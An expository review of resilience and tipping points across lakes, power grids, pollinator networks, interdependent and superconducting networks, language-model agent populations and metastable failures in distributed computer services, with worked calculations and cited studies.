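Menck and colleagues proposed measuring ecological resilience by *basin stability*, the probability that a system returns to its stable state after a random shock. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, set out how to estimate it:

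1. Choose a probability distribution for the state of the system just after a shock, and draw n starting states from it.
2. Simulate the system from each starting state until it is clear where it settles.
3. Count the runs that return to the original stable state.
4. Divide that count by n to get the estimate S.

The standard error is √(S(1 − S)/n), which is below 0.023 for 500 draws. It does not depend on the number of variables in the system, so the method works for large networks whose basin boundaries nobody could map in full.

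The formula is misleading when failures are rare. If all 500 runs return, it gives an error of zero, but the true chance of failure could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence). Rounding can also distort the simulations near a complicated boundary. In Schultz and colleagues' tests of a pendulum with fractal basin boundaries, rounding changed where some runs ended but hardly changed the share that returned. In a second system, every point in one basin had points of another arbitrarily close to it, and rounding changed the estimates by up to 50%.

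Basin stability counts a return no matter how long it takes. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (2016) proposes a version that counts only returns within an acceptable time, so it combines the two kinds of resilience.

Power grids are a good test of basin stability because large shocks hit them often. The generators in a working grid all turn in step, but a short circuit can knock one out of step permanently. In simulations of 1,000 artificial grids with 100 nodes each, basin stability was especially low at nodes next to dead ends, which are connected to the rest of the grid by a single line. In a model of the Northern European grid, adding 27 lines, or 8% of the total, left no node with a basin stability below 0.3, although two nodes became somewhat less stable. Engineering resilience, the speed of return after a small disturbance, could not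 have been used to identify the weak points because it was the same at every node, partly as a result of the model giving all generators the same damping.

Menck and colleagues found that as the wiring in networks of 100 coupled oscillators became more random, the standard stability measure, based on small disturbances, improved while basin stability fell. They suggest that the wiring of real power grids and neural networks, which is neither regular nor fully random, is a compromise between the two kinds of stability.

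### The smallest fatal shock

A system can have high basin stability even if part of the basin's boundary is very close to the stable state. Suppose that a shock can move a system to any point within 10 units of its stable state, with every point equally likely. In 99% of directions the system always returns, but in the other 1% the boundary is 1 unit away. Basin stability is 0.99, yet a shock one-tenth of the maximum size would stop the system from returning if it were in one of those directions. That risk may be acceptable if the shocks are storms, but an attacker could choose the direction.

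Halekotte and Feudel (2020), in *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks*, look for the smallest fatal shock, meaning the smallest sudden change of state that takes a system out of its basin. Their search starts with random shocks and keeps the smallest fatal one. It then repeatedly makes that shock slightly smaller and adjusts its direction to keep it fatal. The search can get stuck on a shock that is smaller than similar fatal shocks but not the smallest overall, so they run it many times. Even then, they cannot rule out a smaller fatal shock, so the result is an upper limit on what the system can safely absorb.

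The direction of the shock shows which parts of the system are weak. Halekotte and Feudel applied the method to 59 real networks of plants and their pollinators. In a network from Morant Point in Jamaica, the smallest fatal shock reduced the species in a small branch connected to the rest of the network by a single link, and all ten species in the branch eventually died out. The shock also made many of their competitors elsewhere in the network more abundant, so a conservationist who looked only for losses would miss part of the danger.

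In a model of the power grid of Great Britain, the smallest fatal shock overloaded the one line that connects the seven northernmost nodes to the rest. Those nodes consumed more power than they produced, so the line was heavily loaded before the shock. This result agrees with the low basin stability near dead ends in the other grids.

Which shock is smallest depends on how the researcher measures size. Halekotte and Feudel considered only shocks to the frequencies of a power grid's generators, because the grid's other variables have different units and there is no obvious way to combine them with frequencies. Measuring a shock to both the fish and the phosphorus in a lake would similarly require deciding how many kilograms of fish count as much as a kilogram of phosphorus.

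### How many agents have to change their minds

The conformity rule that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to language models is simpler, because the number of agents on each side describes the whole state. In the example with β = 1.5 and h = 0.05, the basin boundary is just above 42% support for the first opinion. With 50 agents, about 47 support that opinion in the upper stable state, and the population tips if support falls to 21. The smallest shock that tips the population therefore changes the minds of 26 supporters. It doesn't matter which 26, because every agent sees all the others.

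A shock of 26 agents is much larger than the seven stubborn agents that can tip the same population. The 26 change their answers once and then follow the rule again, whereas the seven keep giving the same answer until the others switch. A population that tolerates a large temporary shock (a pulse) can therefore still be tipped by a small sustained one (a press).

Basin stability depends on what shocks one assumes. Suppose that a shock scrambles everyone's opinions, so that each agent has a 50% chance of ending up on either side. The probability that the population returns to the upper state depends on whether the agents are scrambled separately or together:

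| How the shock sets opinions | Correlation between two agents | Return, 50 agents | Return, 500 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate coin flip for each agent | 0 | 0.84 | 0.9997 |
| Every balance equally likely | 1/3 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| One coin flip for all agents | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If each agent flips a separate coin, support in a large group stays close to 50%, above the boundary at 42%, but if one coin flip decides for everyone, half of all shocks are fatal whatever the size of the group. Treating every balance as equally likely implies a fairly strong correlation between the agents, even though it may seem a neutral choice.

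Even a weak correlation between the shocks to different agents removes most of the protection that comes from having many agents. At a correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated coin flips, gives a return probability of about 0.65 for 50 agents and 0.67 for 500. A safety estimate that assumes independent shocks could put the risk that 500 agents fail to return at 3 in 10,000 when it is about one in three.

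The boundary is also less sharp than these figures imply, because chance in the agents' later replies can still carry a population across it. Under the fitted rule, allowing for this lowers the probability of return after separate coin flips from 0.84 to about 0.74 for 50 agents, and from 0.9997 to about 0.97 for 500.

A single shock may well disturb many agents at once if they share a model. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared how strongly agents responded to one another with how strongly they followed a built-in bias. The bias was stronger in every model tested. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, its strength was about 2.8, compared with 0.35 for the influence of other agents. The agents agreed mainly because each independently followed the same bias. A misleading document that all of them read could therefore push many of them in the same direction.

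This evidence is indirect, because we cannot infer from a shared bias how strongly the effects of a shock are correlated. The agents also influenced each other only weakly, whereas De Marzo and colleagues measured strong conformity, so the strength of this influence probably depends on the task and the prompt. But independence is a poor default assumption for copies of one model. *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks* (2016) extends basin stability to shocks that hit several parts of a network at once, which would suit such a population better than testing one agent at a time.

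### Slowing down as a warning

To measure basin stability, researchers need either a good model or a real system they can risk destroying with shocks. Many have instead looked for warning signs in a system's ordinary fluctuations.

The best-known sign is *critical slowing down*, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a fold. In the lake model, a small excess of phosphorus shrinks at a rate equal to the slope of the loss line minus the slope of the recycling curve. The two slopes are equal at the fold, so the rate falls to zero there. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) gives the general version for systems with many variables, in which the slowest recovery rate (the real part of the dominant eigenvalue) approaches zero.

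Slower recovery leaves two traces in a series of measurements. Each value is more like the one before it, which raises the *lag-1 autocorrelation* (the correlation between successive measurements). Disturbances also pile up before the system has recovered from earlier ones, which raises the variance. For the lake with b = 0.55, whose clear state disappears at an inflow of 0.0834, measurements one unit of time apart would give:

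| Inflow | Time to halve a small disturbance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | 2.6 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.080 | 7.8 | 0.91 | 3 |
| 0.083 | 25 | 0.97 | 9.5 |

The signal is clear in theory but hard to detect in a short record. With 50 measurements at each inflow, the standard errors of the first two autocorrelations are about 0.09 and 0.06, so the difference between 0.77 and 0.91 could easily be due to chance. Most of the change also comes late, when the inflow is within half a per cent of the fold.

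*Human Values Matter* (2026) applied the idea to simulated communities of language-model agents that live off a limited resource. The lag-1 autocorrelation was 0.985 under one set of conditions and 0.958 when the researchers removed a particular value from the agents. If the fluctuations follow a first-order autoregressive model, a small disturbance takes about 46 rounds to halve in the first case and 16 in the second. The researchers took the higher figure as a sign that the community was closer to a tipping point. That may be right, but a community can also recover slowly without a fold nearby, so the autocorrelation alone cannot establish this.

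### False alarms and missed collapses

A system can slow down before a change that is smooth and fully reversible. Weissmann and Shnerb's example is the standard model of a disease that leaves no immunity. In this model, the number of cases returns to its usual level at the rate R0 − 1, so the return is ten times slower at R0 = 1.1 than at R0 = 2. As R0 falls to 1, the usual number of cases shrinks gradually to zero, with no jump and no hysteresis. Slowing down can therefore be a sign that a change is near, but we can't tell from it whether the change will be hard to undo.

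Collapses can also come without warning. In the rainforest model, growth stops suddenly at the critical cover, so the forest recovers from small losses as quickly as ever until the stable state disappears. Real forests probably have a less abrupt threshold, but the example shows that a system can be close to collapse even if its recovery hasn't slowed.

Weissmann and Shnerb describe another way to miss a collapse, which is to wait for recovery to become very slow. In their vegetation model, a large landscape can collapse near the Maxwell point, at a stress of 222, well before the fold at 250. By their equation, the vegetation at 222 still recovers from small, uniform losses more than six times as fast as it does at 249.

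Early warning signals such as critical slowing down have a mixed record at best outside the laboratory. Weissmann and Shnerb accept that experiments have demonstrated critical slowing down, but *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that it gave no useful warning of honey bee colony collapse. The paper also cites earlier work in which such signals falsely predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice, and a study that found them of limited use for real lake data.

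If stubborn agents join the conforming population of 50 agents one at a time, the time it takes to halve a small disturbance rises from 1 round with no stubborn agents to 2.6 rounds with six, and the seventh tips the population. A monitor would need about 70 rounds of data at each stage to be reasonably sure of the difference, so this slowing is a useful warning only if the stubborn agents arrive gradually. If ten arrive together, or if one misleading document changes the minds of 26 agents at once, recovery does not slow beforehand, so the monitor would have no warning.

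## Sudden collapse in networks that depend on each other

A shock can also reach a system through something it depends on. Power stations need computers to control them and the computers need electricity, so a fault in either network can travel to the other and back. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) explains the blackout that covered Italy on 28 September 2003 this way. In its illustration, which uses maps of the Italian power and communication networks, one failed power station shuts down four servers. Three more servers lose their connection to the rest, and the loss of all seven then stops further power stations.

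Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues introduced the model behind this illustration in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, a 2009 preprint that *Nature* published in 2010. The model has become the standard example of a small failure that brings down a whole system.

### How the failures pass back and forth

The model has two networks, A and B, with the same large number of nodes and random links within each. Every node in A depends on one randomly chosen node in B, which depends on it in return. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to its own network's *giant component*, the one connected cluster that contains a sizeable share of all the nodes. Smaller clusters count as failed. The cascade then runs as follows:

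1. An attack removes a random share 1 − p of the nodes in A, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. In A, every node that has lost its connection to the giant component fails, and so does its partner.
3. These losses break up network B, where more nodes lose their connection and fail, together with their partners in A.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until neither network loses any more nodes.

Suppose each node has four links on average. If the attack removes 35% of the pairs, the cascade stops with 46% of all pairs still working. If it removes 40%, the share still working falls to 53% after the first stage, then to 43%, 39%, 36% and 34%. The losses slow to about 1.4 percentage points a stage, then speed up again, and the fifteenth stage destroys what is left of the giant component.

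Havlin and colleagues show the same plateau in simulations of networks with 128,000 nodes. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* that a small repair effort might stop the cascade while it is slow. But someone watching the losses shrink from nine points a stage to less than two could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the worst was over.

### Why the collapse is sudden

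Let k be the mean number of links per node and P the share of all pairs that still work when the cascade stops. In a large random network, a node has kP links to working nodes on average, and the chance that it has at least one is 1 − e^(−kP). A pair works if it survived the attack and if each of its two nodes has such a link in its own network, so

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

In a single network each node needs only one such link, so the bracket is not squared. The right-hand side is steepest at P = 0 and flattens as P grows, so the working share shrinks smoothly as p falls and reaches zero at p = 1/k.

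Squaring the bracket makes the curve S-shaped. When few pairs work, it is very unlikely that both nodes of a failed pair have a working neighbour, so the curve starts almost flat, then steepens and levels off. As in the lake model, a stable state and a basin boundary then meet at a fold.

To find the fold, write y for kP. The equation becomes

kp = y/(1 − e^(−y))².

The right-hand side is smallest when e^y = 1 + 2y, which gives y = 1.2564 and kp = 2.4554. The giant component therefore disappears when p falls below 2.4554/k, and just before that P is still 1.2564/k. (The abstract of the preprint prints 2.445, but the equations in the same paper give 2.4554, as does the later review by Havlin and colleagues.)

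With k = 4, the two networks collapse when p falls below 0.61, and P drops from about 0.31 to zero. A single network with the same number of links keeps a giant component until p falls to 0.25. Randomly removing 39% of one network is therefore enough to collapse a dependent pair, whereas a single network breaks up only after losing 75%.

A few highly connected hubs usually hold a single network together under random damage. Dependence between networks also removes this advantage, because a hub may have a poorly connected partner in the other network and fail when that partner does. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, among networks averaging four links per node, a more uneven distribution of links made the dependent pair more fragile.

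### A jump is not the same as hysteresis

The model explains the jump, but it assumes that the failure is irreversible because it has no rule by which a failed node could start working again. It therefore can't represent the return of Italy's power. If engineers replace every node the attack removed, so that p returns to 1, two plausible recovery rules lead to opposite outcomes.

Under the first rule, the engineers can restart every node at the same moment. With k = 4, about 96% of the pairs then work, as they did before the attack. The networks collapse and recover at the same value of p, 0.61, so the jump has no hysteresis.

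Under the second rule, a failed pair can restart only when each of its nodes has a link to a working node. After a total collapse no pair can go first, so the collapse is an absorbing state. Recovery needs someone to start a share s of the pairs and keep them running by other means. The working share then settles at the lowest solution of

P = s + (1 − s)(1 − e^(−kP))².

With k = 4, keeping 1% of the pairs running brings the total to only about 1.2%, while keeping 2% running restores 96%. The threshold is close to 1.9%.

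A sudden collapse in this model is not evidence that a real network would be hard to restore. Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, note that dependency links in such models typically pass on failure but not recovery, and say that long-range dependence produces a hysteresis loop. But a loop requires a way for the network to recover, and its width depends on the recovery rule the modeller adds.

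### Networks whose nodes recover

In 2014 Antonio Majdandzic and co-workers published a model of a single network whose nodes can recover. As Valdez and colleagues describe it, nodes fail on their own or because too few of their neighbours are active, and become active again after a while. The share of active nodes shows hysteresis.

*Multiple Tipping Points and Optimal Repairing in Interacting Networks* (Majdandzic, Braunstein and colleagues, 2015) extended this to two networks that depend on each other. A node can fail because of an internal fault, because at least half of its neighbours have failed, or because its partner in the other network has failed. It recovers from each kind of failure after a set time, which is longest for internal faults. The driver is c, the share of nodes with internal faults.

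Take one network alone first, in which every node has 16 neighbours. Let a be the share of nodes that have failed for any reason, and F(a) the chance that at least eight of a node's neighbours have failed. Let r measure how likely such a damaged neighbourhood is to bring a node down. Then their equation reduces to

1 − a = (1 − c)(1 − rF(a)).

If two identical networks depend on each other and have equal fault levels, the right-hand side gains a factor (1 − da), where d is the chance that a failed partner brings a node down. With d = 0.15, the value that Majdandzic and colleagues use, the thresholds are:

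| Network | Internal faults at collapse | Internal faults at recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One network, r = 0.4 | no sudden collapse | no threshold |
| One network, r = 0.6 | 28% | 18% |
| One network, r = 0.8 | 26% | below zero |
| Two dependent networks, r = 0.6 | 24% | 9% |

The first three rows match the three kinds of lake. In the failed state, nodes keep recovering, but most of their neighbours are down, so they soon fail again. At r = 0.6 this loop continues only if there are some internal faults, while above about 0.69 it continues even after engineers have mended them all.

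Two networks that depend on each other collapse at a lower level of faults than a single network, and the cut in faults needed for recovery rises from 38% to 61%. Unlike the result of Buldyrev and colleagues, this is hysteresis derived from a recovery rule.

When the two networks have different fault levels, up to four stable states are possible: both networks mostly active, both mostly failed, or either one mostly active while the other has mostly failed. With internal faults at 16% in both networks, the system can be in any of the four, depending on its past. Ten of the twelve conceivable transitions between these states occur. The other two would require the active and failed networks to swap places in one step, which cannot happen because extra damage to the active network also harms the failed one. A map of the two fault levels also has four *triple points*, where one type of transition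 gives way to another and three states can exist. These points matter for deciding how to divide repairs between the networks.

In simulations with only 100 nodes in each network, the system switched back and forth at random among the four states. This switching depends on every node being able to recover. *Predicting Lifetime of Dynamical Networks Experiencing Persistent Random Attacks* (2014) studied a similar model in which some failed nodes never recovered. The switching then stopped, and activity gradually died out.

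Majdandzic and colleagues looked for the same flipping in the price of insurance against default on government debt, for 18 European and 8 Latin American countries between 2005 and 2014. They counted a country as active if its price had risen over the past year. Most of the time, either nearly all or very few of a region's countries were active, and sometimes both regions switched together. This resembles the model's behavior but is weak evidence for the model, since a worldwide crisis would also push up many prices at once. The data also did not include a driver that rose and fell again, so they cannot show whether there was hysteresis.

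### Repair during the cascade

A repair crew can also work while failures are still spreading. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2018) adds such a crew to the model of Buldyrev and colleagues. After each round of failures, the crew repairs, with probability γ, each failed pair whose two nodes both border the giant components of their respective networks. A node further away would fail again at once if repaired, because it would have no connection to the working part.

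For any given attack, there is a critical value of γ above which the crew eventually restores the whole system and below which everything collapses, with no intermediate outcome. If the attack is severe enough, the system collapses even when the crew repairs every eligible pair. When every node has five links, networks without repair collapse if the attack leaves less than about 47% of the nodes. With γ = 0.5, this limit falls to about 39%. In the calculations, the system recovered fully with 39.2% of the nodes left and collapsed with 39.1%.

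This is a basin boundary rather than hysteresis, because the attack is a pulse. The repair rule again makes the collapsed state absorbing. The crew can only make repairs at the borders of the giant components, so once those components are gone it can repair nothing, however large γ is. A real crew could start again from a single power station, but the rule does not allow this.

### A laboratory test

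Nobody can break a national power grid repeatedly to see how it recovers. Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, built two dependent networks small enough to test. Each was a grid of strips made of indium oxide, which carries current without resistance when cold enough. They laid one grid on top of the other, separated by a thin film of aluminium oxide that blocks electric current but lets heat through.

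A segment that stops superconducting has resistance, so the current heats it. The heat passes to the segment above or below it in the other grid and may stop that segment from superconducting too. Current in the second grid then takes other routes and overloads more segments, which heat the first grid. Current flows through the links within each grid, and heat makes the two grids depend on each other.

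The researchers slowly warmed and cooled the device. Measured on its own, each grid lost and regained superconductivity gradually and along the same path, at every current they tried. When currents above about 15 microamps flowed through both grids, the two lost superconductivity together in a jump and regained it together at a lower temperature.

This is much better evidence of hysteresis than any of the ecological surveys. The same device followed two different paths, its state did not affect the outside temperature, and the gap between the paths disappeared when the researchers removed the feedback by running one grid at a time. Lag is also an unlikely explanation because the warming and cooling were slow.

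In the experiment, the segments depend on each other during both heating and cooling. During cooling, the hot segments keep their partners warm and delay recovery. But Yadid and colleagues point out that a segment stops giving off heat when it becomes superconducting, which helps others become superconducting too, so recovery is also a cascade.

A simplified theory of the device also predicts that, at high enough currents, the resistive state would survive even at absolute zero. No amount of cooling would then restore superconductivity, just as no cut in inflow clears a lake with a low loss rate. Switching off the current in both grids would still restore it, because the current produces the heat that sustains the failure.

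The experiment shows that mutual dependence can turn two reversible systems into one with hysteresis. It is not evidence that power grids and communication networks behave this way, because they depend on each other much less uniformly than systems coupled by heat crossing a thin film.

### What makes the collapse gradual

Valdez and colleagues stress that these simplified models are meant to show how a collapse could happen, not to predict what a particular grid will do. In many real cascades, for example, the work of a failed part shifts to other parts and overloads them, as happens in online services. Three features of real networks directly affect whether the collapse is sudden.

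Most real networks depend on each other only in part. Suppose that a share q of the nodes in each network need a partner, that the attack leaves a share p of each network, and that it always takes dependent partners together. If P is the share of each network that still works, then

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))(1 − qe^(−kP)).

With q = 0 this is the equation for a single network, and with q = 1 it is the equation for full dependence. The jump exists only if q is greater than one third, whatever the value of k. For k = 4 the results are:

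| Share of nodes that need a partner | Value of p at which the networks fail | Working share just before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | falls smoothly to zero |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | falls smoothly to zero |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | falls smoothly to zero |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

The simulations that Havlin and colleagues review fit this pattern. Random networks collapsed abruptly when 80% of nodes were dependent and gradually when 10% were. The attack in these simulations hits only one of the networks, so the exact dividing line between abrupt and gradual collapse is different.

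Backups reduce q. A server with its own emergency generator no longer needs the local power station, so enough generators can turn a sudden collapse into a gradual one. With only a few generators, the collapse is still sudden, but the threshold shifts and the jump is smaller. The generators also need enough fuel to outlast the outage, because a server depends on the power station again once its fuel runs out. Di Muro and colleagues cite work in which backing up the nodes with the most links made the networks more robust.

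The distance between nodes that depend on each other can make a collapse more or less abrupt. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) reviews models of two square grids in which each node depends on a partner within a certain distance. If partners are directly opposite each other, both grids break up in the same places and the pair behaves like a single network. If they are a few steps apart, failures stay local and the decline is still gradual. At intermediate distances, a hole opens by chance and spreads until it destroys both grids, and at very long distances the whole system fails at once.

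The intermediate case is the most fragile. Over a range of conditions in which its grids would survive random damage, destroying every node within a critical radius opens a hole that never stops growing. This radius does not depend on the size of the grids, so in a large enough system the attack removes a negligible share of the nodes.

In these models a dependency link is equally strong at any length, but in a physical system it may weaken with distance, as heat does when it spreads. In simulations by Yadid and colleagues, two superconducting grids with long-range heat flow stayed superconducting up to a slightly higher temperature than grids in which heat passed only between opposite segments. They claim this only for the set-up they simulated, but it shows that longer-range dependence is not always more dangerous.

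Distance also affects hysteresis in networks whose nodes recover. Böttcher, Luković and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of embedding on predictability of failure-recovery dynamics in networks*, ran a modified version of Majdandzic's single-network model on a square grid, where nodes have links only to their nearest neighbours. The range of failure rates that gave hysteresis was about 200 times smaller than in the equation that ignores position. At one setting, a random network changed abruptly while the grid changed gradually, although both had four links per node. Replacing some of the grid's short links with longer ones enlarged the region with hysteresis until it matched that of the random network.

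## Computer services that stay overloaded after the cause has gone

An online service can break down while all its machines are running, if they create more work for each other than they can finish. Engineers had separate names for many such cases, including retry storms, death spirals and persistent congestion. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) grouped them as *metastable failures*. In a metastable failure, a temporary event overloads a service so badly that it completes almost no useful work, and the overload continues after the event has ended.

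Brooker (2021) recommended the paper to anyone who builds large distributed systems (services that run on many machines), but he thought it overstated its novelty because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already know the problem well. Metastable failures are the best-documented example of hysteresis in software, since engineers routinely record load and response times and can reproduce a failure on a test system.

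### Stable, vulnerable and failed services

Bronson and colleagues distinguish three conditions. A service is *stable* if its load is low enough for it to recover from a temporary overload by itself. It is *vulnerable* if it copes with its normal load but a temporary overload could make it fail. It has *failed* if the overload persists after its cause has gone. In the terms used for lakes, a stable service has only one stable state at its current load. Vulnerable and failed services both have two, but a vulnerable service is in the good state and a failed service is in the bad one.

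The event that overloads the service is the *trigger*, and the feedback that keeps it overloaded afterwards is the *sustaining effect*. *It is OK to be Metastable* (Charapko, 2024) describes the trigger as sending the system "over the hump", that is, across the basin boundary.

In a retry storm, clients keep a service overloaded by repeating requests that got no answer. For example, a database might be able to handle 300 requests a second and receive 280, with each client retrying once if it gets no answer within a second. If the database stalls completely for 1.5 seconds, 420 requests will be waiting by the end of the stall, along with 140 retries of the earliest ones. The database needs almost 1.9 seconds to work through all 560, so new requests also wait more than a second, and their clients retry too.

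The load is now 560 requests a second, and it stays there although the stall is over and underlying demand is no higher than before. The database still processes 300 requests a second, but it takes them in order of arrival, so by the time it answers, the client has stopped waiting. A stall of less than a second would have done no harm, because no request would have timed out.

Cutting the clients' demand to 200 requests a second does not help, because retries double the load to 400. The database recovers only if the clients' demand falls below 150. Even with demand at 140, a queue of 3,000 requests shrinks by only 20 a second, so more than two minutes pass before answers arrive in time again.

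In this example, the clients' demand is the driver, and the queue and retries are part of the state. When demand is between 150 and 300, the database can be working or overloaded, depending on its past.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a general version of the lower limit. A service is certain to recover once the trigger has gone if its normal load is below

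C / (w_L × w_C),

where C is its normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which feedback can divide the capacity. With one retry, w_L is 2 and w_C is 1, so the limit is 150. With two retries it falls to 100, with four to 60, and with unlimited retries to zero. If clients never retry, this database has no hysteresis.

Above the limit, a service is still safe if the trigger ends before the load has grown by a factor greater than the ratio of capacity to normal load. The database can take 7% growth at 280 requests a second and 50% at 200.

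Operators accept this risk because staying below the limit is expensive. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. It sits behind a cache, a fast store of recent answers, which handles 90% of requests, so together they can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 reach the database and most of them time out. Answers that come too late never get into the cache, so it stays empty. By the formula, this service is certain to recover only if its load is below 300 requests a second, a tenth of what it can normally serve.

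### Two states at the same load

Huang and colleagues reproduced a retry storm on a real database system, MongoDB, running on three servers. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and then retried up to four times. The researchers briefly cut the processing power of the main server and compared four runs:

| Cut in processing power | Length of cut | Successful requests per second before the cut | Outcome |
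|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | stayed overloaded |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | recovered |

In the run that failed, clients eventually made about 20,000 attempts a second, of which only about 600 succeeded. The database had not recovered when the run ended, about seven minutes after the researchers restored full processing power.

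The first two runs are good evidence of bistability, because the same machines under the same demand ended up in different states. The exact dividing line is less certain, since chance could affect a single run. None of the four runs lowered demand on a database that had already failed, so they do not show how low demand must fall for it to recover.

During a test at peak load at Twitter, requests piled up in a core service and filled its memory. The service then spent more time on garbage collection, the routine that frees memory a program no longer needs. This slowed the service down, so the queue grew further. The feedback sustained the overload by reducing the service's capacity, whereas retries do so by increasing the load.

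The operators cut the load in stages. At one point the load was more than 20% lower than shortly before the peak, but the queue was more than 50% longer. The share of successful requests kept falling even when the load was back at its pre-test level, and the service recovered only when the operators restarted it. In a small test program that Huang and colleagues wrote, the queue also grew when they raised the request rate and stayed long as they lowered it.

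The researchers also had to decide how long a failure must last to count. In a test with a cache, they classed any service that had not recovered within an hour as failed. They expected such a service to recover eventually, because an answer would occasionally arrive in time and go into the cache, but an hour is already a serious outage for a company.

### How often services fail this way

To find out how common such failures are, Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 (according to the conference slides of Huang, 2022) of the incident reports that companies publish after outages, and identified 21 metastable failures. The Twitter incident, which some of them knew from working there, brought the total to 22 failures at 11 organisations. These failures included at least 4 of the 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

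Retries sustained more than half of the 21 published failures in the survey. In over 55%, engineers used *load shedding*, refusing or holding back some of the work. About 45% of the triggers came from engineers' mistakes and undetected bugs, such as a faulty configuration change. The outages lasted from about ten minutes to just over three days, most often 4 to 10 hours.

These figures do not show what share of all failures are metastable. Companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, and rarely on those that end within a minute. Many of the reports also lacked detail, so the researchers relied on their "best judgment" and marked some cases as only plausible.

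At least one of the 21 cases does not fit the researchers' own definition, because a database cluster running at 10% to 30% of its capacity recovered by itself once the trigger had gone. The figure for load shedding also depends partly on how the researchers searched, because they treated certain remedies, including load shedding, as signs of a metastable failure.

Engineers who overlook the feedback can make the next failure worse. In a 2014 outage of SimpleDB, an AWS database, storage servers overloaded a central service with retries and then stopped trying. The engineers blamed the slow recovery on the servers stopping, so they decided that servers should keep retrying. About a year later, storage servers in another AWS database, DynamoDB, caused a similar failure by retrying without backing off. At Spotify, engineers responded to a retry storm by logging more about each failed request.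 In the next incident, the extra logging added work to every retry.

### Parts that destabilise one another

Overload is the usual symptom of a metastable failure. To explain why components that each work properly end up overloaded together, *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how the components react to one another. It starts from self-stabilising components, each of which returns to normal after a shock as long as the others behave well. For example, a server clears its backlog if requests arrive more slowly than it can process them, and a client clears its list of unanswered requests if answers arrive faster than it makes new requests.

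A *metastable fault* is a loop of such components in which each one's recovery actions can push the next one further from normal. In a retry storm, the client sends retries when answers are missing, and these retries lengthen the server's queue. The server works through the queue in order, so it spends time on retries of requests it has already answered. Other requests go unanswered as a result, and the client sends more retries.

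Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, in their model, a metastable failure can happen only if there is a loop of this kind. This resembles the theorem that two stable states require a positive feedback loop, and in both cases the loop alone is not enough. Whether it leads to a metastable failure depends on scheduling, the order and timing of the components' work.

In one simulation, a server could process 35 requests per time step and received 30 new ones. A client repeated each unanswered request every four steps, without limit. The server recovered after a small surge in demand, but after a larger one, unanswered requests kept piling up even though new requests had returned to 30 per step.

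With unlimited retries, the failure becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts, because repeated requests take up a growing share of the server's work. By a rough calculation, each request is in the queue at least twice once the wait exceeds four steps. At least half of the server's work then goes into repeats, so it answers at most 17.5 different requests per step while 30 new ones arrive. By the time the wait reaches 40 steps, the queue holds about 11 copies of each request, and demand would have to fall to about 3 new requests per step before the queue began to shrink.

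With the same capacity and demand, the server recovers if it keeps retries in a separate queue and handles them only after first attempts. It can then process 35 first attempts per step while 30 arrive, so the backlog of unanswered requests shrinks by 5 per step, however many retries are waiting. Once every request has an answer, clients have nothing left to retry. Farahbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from the combination of the loop and poor scheduling, and that shedding load treats only the symptom.

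Another of their cases comes from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where a program called the cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active. When some servers crashed, the others became overloaded and failed to send the regular signals that showed they were still running. The manager put them to sleep and woke replacements. But a server goes to sleep faster than it wakes up, so for a while even fewer servers shared the load, and they also failed to send their signals. The number of active servers kept rising and falling after the crashed ones had recovered.

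Farahbakhsh and colleagues use this repeating cycle to argue that metastable failures need not look like overload. The cycle still includes overloaded servers, so the case broadens the earlier account without contradicting it. They also designed a manager that delays the sleep command until the replacements are awake, and proved that it recovers, assuming for simplicity that servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active.

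### How long the failed state lasts

Without help, an overload like this might last for ever or eventually end. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, settled this question for a mathematical model of a server and its clients. The model is a Markov chain that tracks how many requests are at the server and how many are waiting for a retry. The server can process 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times.

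In a simulation of this system, demand rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. The queue, which held about 100 requests, had not emptied 600 seconds later. Without retries, it would have cleared in about 200 seconds. When demand fell to 8 after the spike, the server soon recovered.

Huang and colleagues' formula guarantees recovery for this server only below 2.5 requests a second, so it can be much stricter than necessary. It was probably too strict here because a full queue held only ten seconds of work, barely more than the clients' nine-second limit, so a small cut in demand was enough for answers to arrive in time again.

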